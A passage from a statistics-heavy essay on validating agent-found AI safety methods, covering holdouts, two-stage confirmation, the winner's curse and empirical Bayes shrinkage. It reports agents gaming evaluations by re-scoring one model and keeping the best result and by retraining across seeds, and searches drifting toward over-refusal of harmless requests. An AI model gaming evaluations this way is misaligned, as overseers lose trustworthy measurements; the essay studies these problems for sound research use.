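The smallest validation sets in the main experiments had 5,000 items, while the benchmarks in the Anthropic study averaged about 200. With 200 items, the same one-bit procedure would have a margin of about 12 points for the first model and 23 for the seventh improvement.

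The size of a false gain also depends on the number of submissions per item. Chen and colleagues' agents submitted an average of 160 methods for each behaviour, scored on roughly 600 to 1,000 items in total, or about one submission for every five items. At that ratio, combining random filters as in the opening example would create a false gain of about 10 points, compared with about 2 points for 50 submissions on 5,000 items. Ordinary agents overfit much less efficiently than this deliberate strategy, and the winning methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Overfitting is therefore a poor explanation for the largest gains in that study, but it could easily account for a lead of a few points near the top of a leaderboard.

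One-bit feedback may also work less well when improvements are small. Bertran and colleagues think it worked because their agents were often choosing between strategies with large differences in performance. On the gene-expression data, for example, accuracy rose from about 57% to about 75%. Their version reports any improvement, however small, so on a 500-item benchmark a candidate that is no better than the previous best would often beat it by luck, and the agent would build on it. REUSE avoids this by reporting only improvements that pass its test, but with only 500 items it would report almost none.

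Safety methods can be harder to compress than ordinary training recipes, because a long system prompt, a hand-written dataset or a filter's phrase list can hold a lot of information about particular benchmark items. To check for this, an experimenter can give a fresh agent a short description of the winning method and see whether the agent's version scores as well. If it doesn't, the original may depend on details that suit only the benchmark, or the description may have left out something important.

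A method that passes this check can still be useless in deployment, because a short description protects against fitting the noise in a sample of items but not against exploiting a flaw that all the items share. For example, if every harmful request in a benchmark is framed as fiction, a very short rule such as "refuse anything framed as fiction" will score well on new items of the same kind.

All these guarantees also assume that the agent has no other source of information about the items. Many safety benchmarks are public, and if a model saw the questions in training, hiding the scores would not be enough. Bertran and colleagues argue that their agents' gradual progress makes memorisation unlikely in their experiments, but they recommend testing on data collected after the model's training ended.

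## Screening first and confirming on fresh data

Most of these problems disappear if the final test uses items that played no part in the search. The search then only has to produce a *shortlist*, a group of candidates promising enough for a more expensive test. A two-stage design has five steps:

1. Before the search starts, the experimenter puts aside a holdout that the agents can neither see nor score against.
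2. The agents search freely, and the experimenter scores each candidate on a fairly small set of development items.
3. The experimenter freezes the shortlist, the code for each candidate on it, the metric, the limits on side effects and the statistical test.
4. The experimenter retrains every shortlisted candidate with new random seeds and scores the results on the holdout, together with the incumbent.
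5. The experimenter corrects for the number of candidates on the shortlist.

The correction on the holdout only has to count the shortlisted candidates, not the hundreds that were screened out. Shortlisted candidates may have been lucky on the development items, but the holdout is a new sample, so that luck doesn't carry over. If 50 candidates are shortlisted and each is tested at 0.05/50, a null candidate has at most a 0.1% chance of passing, whatever happened during the search. By the union bound, the FWER is at most 5%.

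### The same budget in two stages

The sweep in the worked example scores 1,000 candidates on 500 items, which takes 500,000 item evaluations. Suppose the experimenter instead screens all the candidates on 300 items and confirms the best 50 on 4,000 new ones. The screen takes 300,000 evaluations and the confirmation takes 200,000, so the total is the same.

With 300 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.20/300}$, or 2.6 points, so the real improvements average 1.55 standard errors. The 50th-best candidate measures about 5.3 points better than the incumbent. Roughly 31 of the 100 real improvements and 19 of the 900 null candidates measure at least that much better.

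With 4,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.71 points. A Bonferroni correction for 50 tests requires a gain of 3.09 standard errors, or 2.2 points, and a true 4-point improvement passes 99.5% of the time. The two-stage design therefore finds about 31 real improvements while limiting the FWER to 5%. The actual FWER is about 2%, because only 19 null candidates reach the test. A single stage finds about 20 real improvements with Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% and 3 with Bonferroni.

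The table compares designs that each use 500,000 evaluations in total. The last two columns give the real improvements confirmed with Bonferroni at 5% and with Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%.

| Screening items | Shortlist | Confirmation items | Real candidates on shortlist | Found, 5% FWER | Found, 10% FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 8,000 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 300 | 20 | 10,000 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
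| 300 | 50 | 4,000 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 400 | 50 | 2,000 | 36 | 29 | 36 |
| 250 | 100 | 2,500 | 45 | 39 | 45 |
| 300 | 100 | 2,000 | 49 | 37 | 48 |
| 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 69 | 18 | 57 |

A shortlist of 50 is too short here because the screen drops 69 real candidates, while the confirmation step loses almost none. With Bonferroni, a shortlist of about 100 is best. Benjamini–Hochberg can use a shortlist of 200 because a third of those candidates are real, which loosens its cutoff.

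Two-stage testing helps even more when real improvements are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates are real improvements, screening on 300 items and confirming 50 candidates on 4,000 items finds 4 or 5 of the 10, compared with 0.6 for one-stage Benjamini–Hochberg.

But the two-stage design needs 4,300 different items, while the single stage needs only 500. If the experimenter has 500 items and keeps 200 of them to confirm the top 50 candidates, Bonferroni finds about 1 real improvement and Benjamini–Hochberg about 4. A single stage is better for a small benchmark that nobody can extend, provided the candidates were chosen before anyone saw the scores.

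### Screening in several rounds

A second screening round can find more real improvements with the same 500,000 evaluations. The experimenter could score all 1,000 candidates on 150 items, score the best 300 on another 500, and confirm the top 80 on 2,500 fresh items. With Bonferroni at 5%, this finds about 49 real improvements, compared with 39 for the best two-stage design in the table.

*Successive halving*, which Jamieson and Talwalkar popularised in 2016, takes this idea further. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example that starts with 81 candidates and keeps the best third after each round. If the training per candidate triples each round, from 1 unit to 81, every round uses at most 81 units. The five rounds use at most 405 units in total, while training every candidate fully would take 6,561.

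Cutting training short is riskier than using fewer test items. A score on fewer items is noisier but right on average, whereas a partly trained model may rank low because its method takes longer to show gains. In *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026), stopping at 25% of training made the final choice worse, but stopping at 50% or 75% worked well. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) used successive halving to tune a training method for image generators and robots. The search used about half the compute of trying every setting and matched or beat the reference method on most tasks, but it missed the best setting on one robot task.

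Screening scores seem better for choosing a shortlist than a winner. The screen in *VERDI* (2026), a system that improves models of how an environment behaves, kept 94% of the candidates that a full evaluation would have confirmed, using 43% of the resources. In *AutoQRA* (2026), which searches for ways to compress and fine-tune language models, the three candidates with the best screening scores matched the true top three only 44.7% of the time on average. A model that predicted the full result from the screening result raised this to 67.3%.

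*Faynt* (2026), a project to train agents for a fighting game, compared two training recipes in the last rounds of its search. One beat the other by 0.000026 in loss, about as much as the loss varied when the same model was evaluated twice. The winner then got worse with further training, so the researchers kept both. When a search ends with one candidate, that candidate still needs a test on new items, because its score was used to select it.

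### Pooling the two stages

The confirmation test above ignores the screening scores, which seems wasteful. Geneticists faced the same problem when they tested hundreds of thousands of genetic variants in some of their subjects and followed up the promising ones in the rest. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol et al., 2006) showed that pooling the data from both stages almost always finds more real associations than treating the second stage as a separate replication, even though the pooled test needs a stricter cutoff.

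The advantage comes from using the strength of each first-stage result, as Thomas, Casey and colleagues (2010) explain in *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies*. A separate replication uses only the fact that the result reached the shortlist.

Suppose the experimenter screens the candidates in the example sweep on 450 items and confirms the top 50 on 1,000 new items. A separate Bonferroni test, which uses only the new items, requires a gain of 4.4 points. A pooled test that corrects for all 1,000 candidates happens to require the same gain, but averaged over all 1,450 items. A candidate that gained 7 points in the screen then needs only 3.2 points on the new items, and one that barely made the shortlist needs 4.2. The pooled test finds about 23 real improvements instead of 15, partly because it uses more of the permitted error. Its FWER is about 4%, compared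 with about 1% for the separate test.

Pooling adds almost nothing to the design with 4,000 confirmation items, because that design already confirms nearly every real candidate on its shortlist. Skol and colleagues recommend pooling especially when the first stage uses at least 30% of the samples and sends at least 1% of the variants to the second stage.

Zehetmayer and Posch (2012), in *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs*, studied shortlists of a fixed size. In their simulations, the pooled test found up to 59% more real effects than the separate test. They then reanalysed data on 12,625 gene measurements from myeloma patients with and without bone damage. With 12 patients per group for the screen, 24 for the confirmation and a shortlist of 200, the pooled test gave 109 significant differences and the separate test 37. But for shortlists of five or fewer, the pooled test's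 FDR could reach 11% when the target was 5%.

Pooling the screening and second-stage data is valid only if the screening scores are unbiased before selection. Genetic variants can meet this condition because they exist before the study, but an agent's later candidates do not if the agent reads a leaderboard and designs them to suit the development items. After such an adaptive search, the right choice is to test on the second-stage data alone. Zehetmayer and Posch note that this test keeps its guarantee even if the shortlist was chosen arbitrarily.

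The experimenter can still use the screening scores to weight the confirmation test, giving the strongest candidates looser cutoffs. This is valid even after an adaptive search, because the weights are fixed before anyone sees a holdout score. The experimenter can also reuse the incumbent's holdout answers for every comparison, but errors in the incumbent's score then affect the whole shortlist.

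### Holdouts in practice

An agent's search score can be almost useless for predicting how its methods will perform on fresh data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. The agent received feedback based on six models, while the researchers tested its methods on a seventh. Across 34 methods, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

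The search score can be much more reliable with more data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built agents that compete in past Kaggle contests. The team used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final submission, which they judged on a separate test set. The agents saw their scores on the search data but not its labels. This raised their average ranking by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, compared with letting agents report scores on their own data splits.

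The fresh selection data contributed little of that gain. Choosing the final submission by its search score worked nearly as well, and test results kept improving either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier systems was mostly noise from inconsistent evaluation, in which lucky data splits and faulty scoring code let poor solutions survive. They expect that real overfitting could still become a problem with more compute.

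The August 2026 Anthropic study had a holdout for each unwanted behaviour, but used it for two purposes. Chen and colleagues first checked the top method on each leaderboard, and all ten beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If none of the methods had any effect on that benchmark, all ten would beat the untrained model about once in a thousand tries. The held-out scores had not influenced which methods were on top, so this is a fair test of whether the agents' methods generalise, although it doesn't establish that each of the ten works.

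They then compared the leading methods on the held-out benchmark and sent the best one for further tests. Chen and colleagues point out that this made the benchmark a validation set. If you compare three equally good methods on 200 items with a standard error of 3.2 points, the best score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. The final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and then grades the responses. Nobody had used Petri scores to select these methods, and the methods did better than the untrained model on almost every behaviour and conversation length.

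In the study's larger runs, the agents optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

The Petri results also show that a method's exact rank may mean little. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the winner 5.7 and a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4. The difference between the winner and the mid-ranked method is within the noise. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two behaviours, too few to tell whether methods ranked above the middle are really better than those in the middle. The result still suggests confirming several methods, not just the winner.

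In a smaller experiment, reported in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) used their holdout only once. They gave GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safety of a Gemma 4 model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could evaluate candidates repeatedly on 338 development questions. After it committed to one candidate, C53, they tested that candidate on 337 held-out questions. A candidate was ineligible if, compared with the starting model, it gave more harmful help, raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by more than 5 points, or produced more harmful content on a chosen group of questions.

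C53 met these limits on the development questions. The holdout results were:

| | Official Gemma 4 | Starting model | C53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Harmful help | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The fall in harmful help is far too large to be luck. But C53 refused 7.2 points more harmless requests than the starting model, so it exceeded the 5-point limit. The table's percentages come from grading each answer three times, but the holdout contained only 116 harmless requests. If C53's true refusal rate were exactly 5%, a result this bad would occur about one time in seven. Measuring the rate with a standard error of 1 point would take roughly 670 harmless requests.

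Researchers need to confirm that a candidate stays within the limits on side effects as carefully as they confirm the improvement itself. Refusing more requests is an easy way to raise a safety score, so a search tends to produce candidates close to the over-refusal limit and keep those that pass by luck. In the Anthropic study's 72-billion-parameter run, the winning candidate met that limit by a margin of 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

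### How confirmation can fail

The most obvious mistake is to look at the holdout more than once. If the agent now revised C53 to refuse less, and Skye and Eam tested the new version on the same 337 questions, those questions would become development data. An experimenter can reuse a holdout to screen the next sweep but needs new items to confirm the results.

Leaked items are harder to notice. Suppose 10% of the 4,000 confirmation items are near-copies of development items, and a null candidate has learned to answer all the copies safely. Its failure rate drops by 2 points even though it does no better on new items, and it passes the 2.2-point bar about 40% of the time. Adding more items with the same share of copies makes this worse, because the bar falls while the false gain stays the same. The experimenter should therefore split the data by scenario or source and keep all variants of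 a template on the same side. Chen and colleagues did this for some behaviours by dividing a benchmark into domains or scenarios.

The training seed matters if the claim is about a method. Suppose retraining with a new seed typically changes a model's true failure rate by 2 points. A test of one retrained model on 4,000 items would use a standard error of 0.71 points, but the method's true standard error is 2.1 points. About 15% of null methods would pass instead of 0.1%, and the chance of at least one false discovery on the shortlist of 50 would be about 95%.

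The experimenter can fix this by training more models per method, but not by adding items. With four models per method, each scored on a quarter of the items, the standard error is 1.2 points and about 18 of the 31 real candidates pass. With 16 models per method, about 29 pass. An experimenter who plans to deploy the exact model from the screen should instead test that model without retraining it, because differences between seeds then don't matter.

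The same problem affects comparisons between whole searches. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' setup one at a time to see which mattered, running each version once. When they repeated a version, its results varied by more than the differences between versions.

Even a large holdout can be too small when failures are rare. If the incumbent fails on one prompt in 1,000, it will fail on about 4 prompts in a holdout of 4,000. A candidate that fixed all four and caused no new failures would have a p-value of 1/16, which is not significant even without a correction. To pass at 0.001, a candidate must fix at least ten failures and cause no new ones, which requires about 10,000 prompts. Using prompts that provoke the failure more often reduces the number needed, but the experimenter then measures the failure rate on difficult prompts instead of in ordinary use.

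A biased judge will make the same errors in both stages. Thomas and colleagues warn that when biased measurement causes some of the false positives, the strongest results are more likely to be false. In the earlier example, an AI judge made 300 null candidates look 4 points better. The top 50 would contain about 12 real candidates and 36 of those null ones, and nearly all of them would pass confirmation on fresh items. Human graders should therefore check at least a sample of the answers at the confirmation stage.

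### AI critics as filters

Developers also use AI models to filter claims, which takes far fewer resources than running new experiments. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, tested this with five language models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of scientific novelty. The models often answered "uncertain" instead of rejecting false claims, and they missed many more true ones. In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate was undefined.

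The errors differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything, and 75% of what it accepted was false. Repeatedly asking models to refine their own claims raised the FDR for all five. Newer models may do better, but an experimenter can't assume that a critic is strict just because it was instructed to be.

Strict judges can also reject good ideas. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested AI judges on 380 research proposals that disguised existing work as new. A rule that rejected a proposal if any central claim seemed to follow from earlier work caught all 380, but it rejected 56.8% of the truly new ideas. A judge that weighed the claims together rejected 1.5% of the truly new ideas but missed more of the disguised proposals.

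If a critic wrongly rejected 57% of the real candidates in the worked sweep, at most 43 of them could reach the shortlist. The critic could still be worth using if it removed nearly all the null candidates. To estimate both rejection rates, the experimenter can include some retrained incumbents and some known improvements among the candidates and count how many of each the critic rejects.

A critic that only helps choose the shortlist cannot invalidate the confirmation test, no matter how biased it is, as long as it has no access to the holdout data. When choosing the shortlist, the experimenter should treat candidates marked "uncertain" like any others, because their screening scores will usually be more informative than the critic's label.

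## Estimating how good the winner is

A confirmation test shows whether a candidate beats the incumbent, but a developer often needs to know by how much, for example when deciding whether a safety gain is worth a 5-point rise in refusals of harmless requests. In the worked sweep, the top candidate is almost always a real improvement, but its measured gain over the incumbent is about 9 points, while its true gain is 4. This upward bias in a score selected for being the highest is called the *winner's curse*.

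### The size of the winner's curse

The measured gain of candidate $i$ is $\theta_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\theta_i is its true gain and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A candidate can lead because either part is large. The noise averages zero over all candidates, but the winner's noise is above zero on average.

If all $m$ candidates are null, the winner's measured gain is simply the largest of $m$ noise terms, $M$. When the noise is normal with a standard error of $\sigma$, any positive number $t$ gives

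$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tM}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\right] = m\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because $e^{tM}$ is one of the positive terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and setting $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}/\sigma$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}.$$

For 1,000 null candidates with a standard error of 2 points, this limit is 7.4 points, even if their results are correlated. The exact average for independent results is 6.5 points. This average grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 3.1 points for 10 to 5.0 for 100 and 7.7 for 10,000.

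In the worked sweep, the luckiest of the 100 real candidates gains about 5 points from noise, so it measures 9 points better than the incumbent when its true gain is about 4. The best of the 900 null candidates measures about 6.4 points better and wins in only about 1% of sweeps. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for a score of 9 runs from 5.1 to 12.9, which excludes the true gain. Across repeated sweeps, such intervals would contain the winner's true gain about 7% of the time.

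Stricter tests make the overstatement worse. The real candidates that pass at the 0.05 level have an average measured gain of 5.2 points, compared with 6.8 for those that pass Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit and 8.6 for those that pass Bonferroni, although all have a true gain of 4. The few candidates that pass the strictest test are the most likely to be real, but chance also inflates their measured gains the most.

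The winner's curse also occurs, on a smaller scale, when the experimenter picks the best result from a confirmation stage. In the earlier design that confirmed 31 real candidates on 4,000 fresh items, the top candidate would measure about 5.5 points better than the incumbent.

In the Anthropic study, the bias favours the agents, because Chen and colleagues compared the best of roughly 150 agent methods with the best of about four human ideas per behaviour. Suppose the untrained model passes half the items on each of four 200-item benchmarks, and the trained model's results differ on 20% of the items. The noise in the combined score is then about 3 points of headroom. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 would score about 8 points too high and the best of four about 3, so the agents would appear to lead by 5 points because they made more attempts.

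The 8 points are an upper limit for this level of noise, because the winner's noise can't exceed the largest noise in the sweep. The smallest winning score is 26%, and 8 points of luck could account for nearly a third of it.

### Running the same model again

An agent can exploit the winner's curse by scoring one model repeatedly and reporting the best result. Agents tried this in most of the cheating cases that Chen and colleagues found. The possible gain depends on which parts of the noise change between attempts.

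| What the agent repeats | New training run | New sampled answers | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the same model again | no | yes | no |
| Retrains with a new seed | yes | yes | no |
| Scores the same model on new items | no | yes | yes |

Suppose half of the variance in the worked sweep comes from the choice of items and half from randomly sampled answers. Each source then contributes, on average, 2.5 of the winner's 5 points of luck. If the winner and the incumbent answer the same 500 items again, the measured gain drops from 9 to about 6.5 points. It drops to 4 only on new items. A developer who repeats the evaluation on the old items could wrongly conclude that a gain of 6.5 points has replicated.

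Repeating an evaluation is good practice if the experimenter averages all the results. Averaging ten repeats would remove most of the sampling noise, but not the luck in which items were chosen. Reporting only the best of the ten would overstate the model's average score on those items by about 2 points.

Retraining gives an agent more noise to exploit. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), Claude agents could submit an unlimited number of attempts at training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model, used it to train the next generation, and then repeated this. Limiting submissions prevented this kind of exploitation only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

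One of the leading methods in that study closed 78% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. When Wen and colleagues tried it with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to get a useful signal from the larger model, so this result isn't clear evidence of a winner's curse.

### Confidence intervals for the winner

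*Selective inference* is the branch of statistics that deals with estimates selected using the same data that produced them. Its methods differ mainly in what they guarantee. The table applies several of them to a typical winner in the worked sweep, with a measured improvement of 9.0 points over the incumbent, compared with 8.3 for the runner-up. The calculations assume that the results are independent.

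| Method | 95% interval, in points | What the 95% refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 5.1 to 12.9 | a candidate chosen in advance |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni) | 0.9 to 17.1 | all 1,000 intervals being correct |
| False coverage rate, 22 selected | 2.5 to 15.5 | the average over the selected candidates |
| Conditional | −12.2 to 12.4 | sweeps that this same candidate wins |
| Hybrid | −0.1 to 12.5 | all sweeps, whichever candidate wins |

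*Simultaneous* intervals, such as the Bonferroni intervals described earlier, are the simplest option. If all 1,000 contain their true values, so does the winner's, however the experimenter chose it. But each interval has to be wider because the guarantee also covers candidates that nobody will report.

The *false coverage rate* is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values. Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced it in 2005 as the counterpart of the false discovery rate. To keep it below 5% after selecting $R$ of $m$ candidates, the experimenter gives each interval an error probability of $0.05R/m$. For the 22 candidates that pass Benjamini–Hochberg in the worked sweep, each interval extends 6.5 points either side of the estimate, compared with 8.1 under Bonferroni. For a single winner, the two methods give the same interval.

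This guarantee is an average, so the error rate can be higher in part of the list. A null candidate that makes the list of 22 has about a one-in-four chance of an interval that excludes zero. The overall rate stays low because only about two of the 22 are null.

*Conditional* intervals give a stronger guarantee. They must be right 95% of the time among the sweeps that a particular candidate wins. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the appropriate standard when the question is about one named treatment, chosen because it won. Simultaneous intervals don't meet this standard, because in the rare sweeps that a null candidate wins, its simultaneous interval excludes zero about two times in three.

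### Why a close runner-up matters

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, derive conditional intervals from the fact that a winner must have beaten the runner-up. If the runner-up measured $r$ points, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below $r$ cut off. A winner with a true gain of $\mu$ would then score 9 or more with probability

$$\frac{Q\left((9-\mu)/2\right)}{Q\left((r-\mu)/2\right)},$$

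where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of $\mu$ that makes this ratio 0.025, and the upper end makes it 0.975. Setting the ratio to 0.5 gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

| Runner-up's measured gain | Conditional 95% interval | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.3 to 12.9 | 8.9 |
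| 7.0 | 1.1 to 12.9 | 8.4 |
| 8.3 | −12.2 to 12.4 | 5.6 |
| 8.9 | −139 to 10.0 | −18.6 |

The last row is impossible, since no candidate can do 139 points worse on a percentage scale. It arises because the method treats a narrow win as evidence of a bad candidate. When a very bad candidate scores above 8.9, it nearly always does so by a tiny margin, whereas a good candidate usually wins by more. But a very bad candidate would hardly ever score above 8.9, and the method doesn't account for that.

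*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains the same weakness more simply. The winner passes the conditional test only if its p-value is below $\alpha$ times the next smallest. In the worked sweep, the typical winner has a p-value of 0.0000034, which easily passes Bonferroni. But the runner-up's p-value is only about five times as large, so the conditional test at the 0.05 level can't rule out a gain of zero.

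The top candidates in large sweeps tend to score close together, and the average gap between the top two in the worked sweep is only 0.7 points. When one candidate is far ahead, the conditional interval is almost the same as the uncorrected one.

Andrews and colleagues also propose a *hybrid* interval that avoids the extreme widths. It starts with a very conservative simultaneous interval, which uses a small part of the 5% error budget, and applies the conditional calculation only to values inside it. The hybrid interval in the table above uses a tenth of the budget for the first step and is about half as wide as the conditional one. Unlike the conditional interval, a hybrid interval has no guarantee for each particular winner.

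The correction can be large in real data. When Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on offers to match charitable donations, their corrected estimates for the best-performing offer were below the lower end of its ordinary confidence interval.

### Ignoring candidates that could not have won

*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) narrows simultaneous intervals by correcting only for candidates that could plausibly have won. The method uses part of the allowed error rate to rule out the others. Its intervals were wider on average than hybrid intervals in the simulations of *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), but it doesn't need normally distributed data.

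*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes their later *zoom correction*, which does not split the error budget this way. The simplest version of the correction starts with the Bonferroni interval and checks the worst candidate. If that candidate trails the winner by more than four times the interval's half-width, the method drops it, deducts a small amount from the error budget, and recalculates the interval for the remaining candidates. This gives the lower end of the interval. A similar rule gives the upper end, which is never further from the winner's score than the lower end because that score is biased upwards.

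The zoom correction doesn't help in the worked sweep. The half-width is 8.1 points, so the method drops a candidate only if it is more than 32 points behind the winner, and the worst is only about 15 points behind. If 990 of the candidates had instead damaged the model and scored 40 points below the winner, the method would correct for only the other ten. The interval would then run from 3.4 to 14.6 points.

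Bakshi and colleagues add a little randomness to the selection. The experimenter usually picks the top scorer but sometimes a close rival, and decides beforehand how much measured performance to give up on average. The chance of selecting each candidate then has an exact formula, which gives a conditional interval without a sharp cutoff at the runner-up's score. In one simulation, the older conditional intervals were nearly six times as long as the new ones, and the randomised selection was almost as good as always choosing the top scorer. The selection has to be made with this method, so it can't correct the estimate for a winner that an agent has already picked by its score.

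A fresh test is still much more informative if the experimenter can run one. With 4,000 new items, the winner's interval would extend only 1.4 points either side of its new score. Without new items, the experimenter can also use *shrinkage*, which pulls the winner's measured gain towards the typical gain in the sweep.

### The value of the search

These intervals estimate the gain from one particular candidate. A developer deciding whether to run the agents again needs to know the average true gain from whatever candidate such a search would choose, which can be very different. For example, if a search finds a 10-point improvement in one run out of five and nothing in the others, the average gain is 2 points per run.

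Measuring the value of a search properly requires repeating it. Chen and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from starting with a human idea by comparing 30 runs that began with one to 30 that didn't. The two groups performed similarly. The winner's curse inflates the best score in every run, but the inflation should largely cancel out of the comparison when both groups have tried the same number of methods.

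*SIREN* (Zhang et al., May 2026) estimates the value of a selection procedure without repeating the search. It is meant for systems that tune prompts or language-model programs on benchmark items.

1. When the search ends, the experimenter freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores them on items the search never used.
2. SIREN randomly splits those items in half. The scores on one half determine how much weight each candidate gets.
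3. The other half provides the weighted average score of the shortlist.
4. SIREN repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.
5. The item-reweighting bootstrap mentioned earlier then gives a confidence interval that accounts for each item's effect on both the measured scores and the candidates' weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models with two search methods and four search budgets, which gave 44 comparisons for each subject and search method. For each comparison, they asked whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. They computed the reference answer by averaging SIREN's selection rule over 100,000 random splits.

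| Subject and search method | Winner's score above the reference | Correct verdicts using the winner's score | Correct verdicts using SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.1 points | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.4 points | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.9 points | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.0 points | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

DSPy is a software library for building and tuning language-model programs. In one mathematics comparison, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 21.4% with the best tuned prompt. SIREN and the reference both gave 19.3% for the tuned system, which makes the apparent improvement a slight loss.

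But most of that difference probably isn't luck. SIREN's weights in these experiments were nearly equal: a prompt with 40% accuracy got only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. So the reference is close to the average of the shortlist, and the best prompt can score above it just by being better than the others.

Zhang and colleagues checked this on fresh data by comparing each method's estimate with the quantity it was meant to estimate. The winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24, and each gave the correct verdict in 165 of 176 comparisons. In these experiments, a developer planning to deploy the single best prompt would have had little reason to distrust its score.

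Nearly equal weights make the statistics more reliable. In a simulation with closely matched candidates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the procedure always chose the top scorer, compared with at least 93.7% with SIREN's smoother weights. A developer who uses SIREN for a safety sweep should set the weights to match how the team will choose a model. Even then, the interval describes selection from one finished shortlist and does not account for how much the shortlist would change if the agents searched again.

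## Shrinking every estimate instead of correcting every test

The corrections so far tighten the cutoff or widen the interval around a candidate's measured gain, but leave the gain itself unchanged. In a large sweep, the gain can be corrected too, because the scores together show how large the true effects tend to be. If most candidates have no effect and the rest gain about 4 points, a measured gain of 9 points is almost certainly inflated by noise. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the distribution of true effects, called the *prior*, from the sweep itself and use it to correct every estimate.

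### The two-group model

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes the simplest version, which geneticists use when they test thousands of genes at once. A share $\pi_0$ of the candidates are null, and their scores have density $f_0$. The others have density $f_1$. By Bayes' rule, a candidate with score $z$ is null with probability

$$\text{fdr}(z) = \frac{\pi_0 f_0(z)}{\pi_0 f_0(z) + (1-\pi_0) f_1(z)}.$$

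This is the *local false discovery rate*. In the worked sweep, $z$ is the measured gain in standard errors. It centres on 0 for null candidates and on 2 for real ones, so the formula becomes $9/(9+e^{2z-2})$. Real candidates gain 4 points and null ones gain nothing, so the expected true gain is 4 points times the probability that the candidate is real.

| Measured gain | $z$ | Probability of being null | Expected true gain |
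|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points (p = 0.05) | 1.645 | 71% | 1.2 points |
| 4.0 points | 2 | 55% | 1.8 points |
| 5.7 points (Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff) | 2.85 | 18% | 3.3 points |
| 6.0 points | 3 | 14% | 3.4 points |
| 9.0 points | 4.5 | under 1% | 4.0 points |

The Benjamini–Hochberg list is 9% null on average, but a candidate that barely makes it has an 18% chance of being null. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, agrees with a commentator's suggestion to use the ordinary FDR to choose the list and the local rate to show how certain each entry is. Efron usually reports genes with a local rate of at most 20%. In the worked sweep, that means a gain of at least 5.6 points, which is almost the same as the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff.

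A histogram of all the scores estimates the whole denominator, so an experimenter doesn't need to know $f_1$. In a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, 17 genes had scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where chance alone would produce about 2.7. The estimated share of nulls among those 17 was therefore roughly 16%, or 24% after Efron smoothed the histogram.

The same calculation shows whether a sweep has enough power. Efron estimated that about 7% of the genes had real effects, but given their scores, those genes still had a 68% probability of being null on average. A repeat of the study would produce a list that barely overlapped with the first. The worked sweep has the same weakness, since its real candidates have an average probability of about 53% of being null. If the experimenter ran it twice, Benjamini–Hochberg would accept about 20 real candidates each time, but only about 4 would be on both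 lists.

Candidates that looked promising beforehand can have their own prior. If earlier research gives a candidate a 50% chance of working instead of 10%, a score of $z = 2$ leaves it with a 12% chance of being null instead of 55%.

### Four ways to shrink a score

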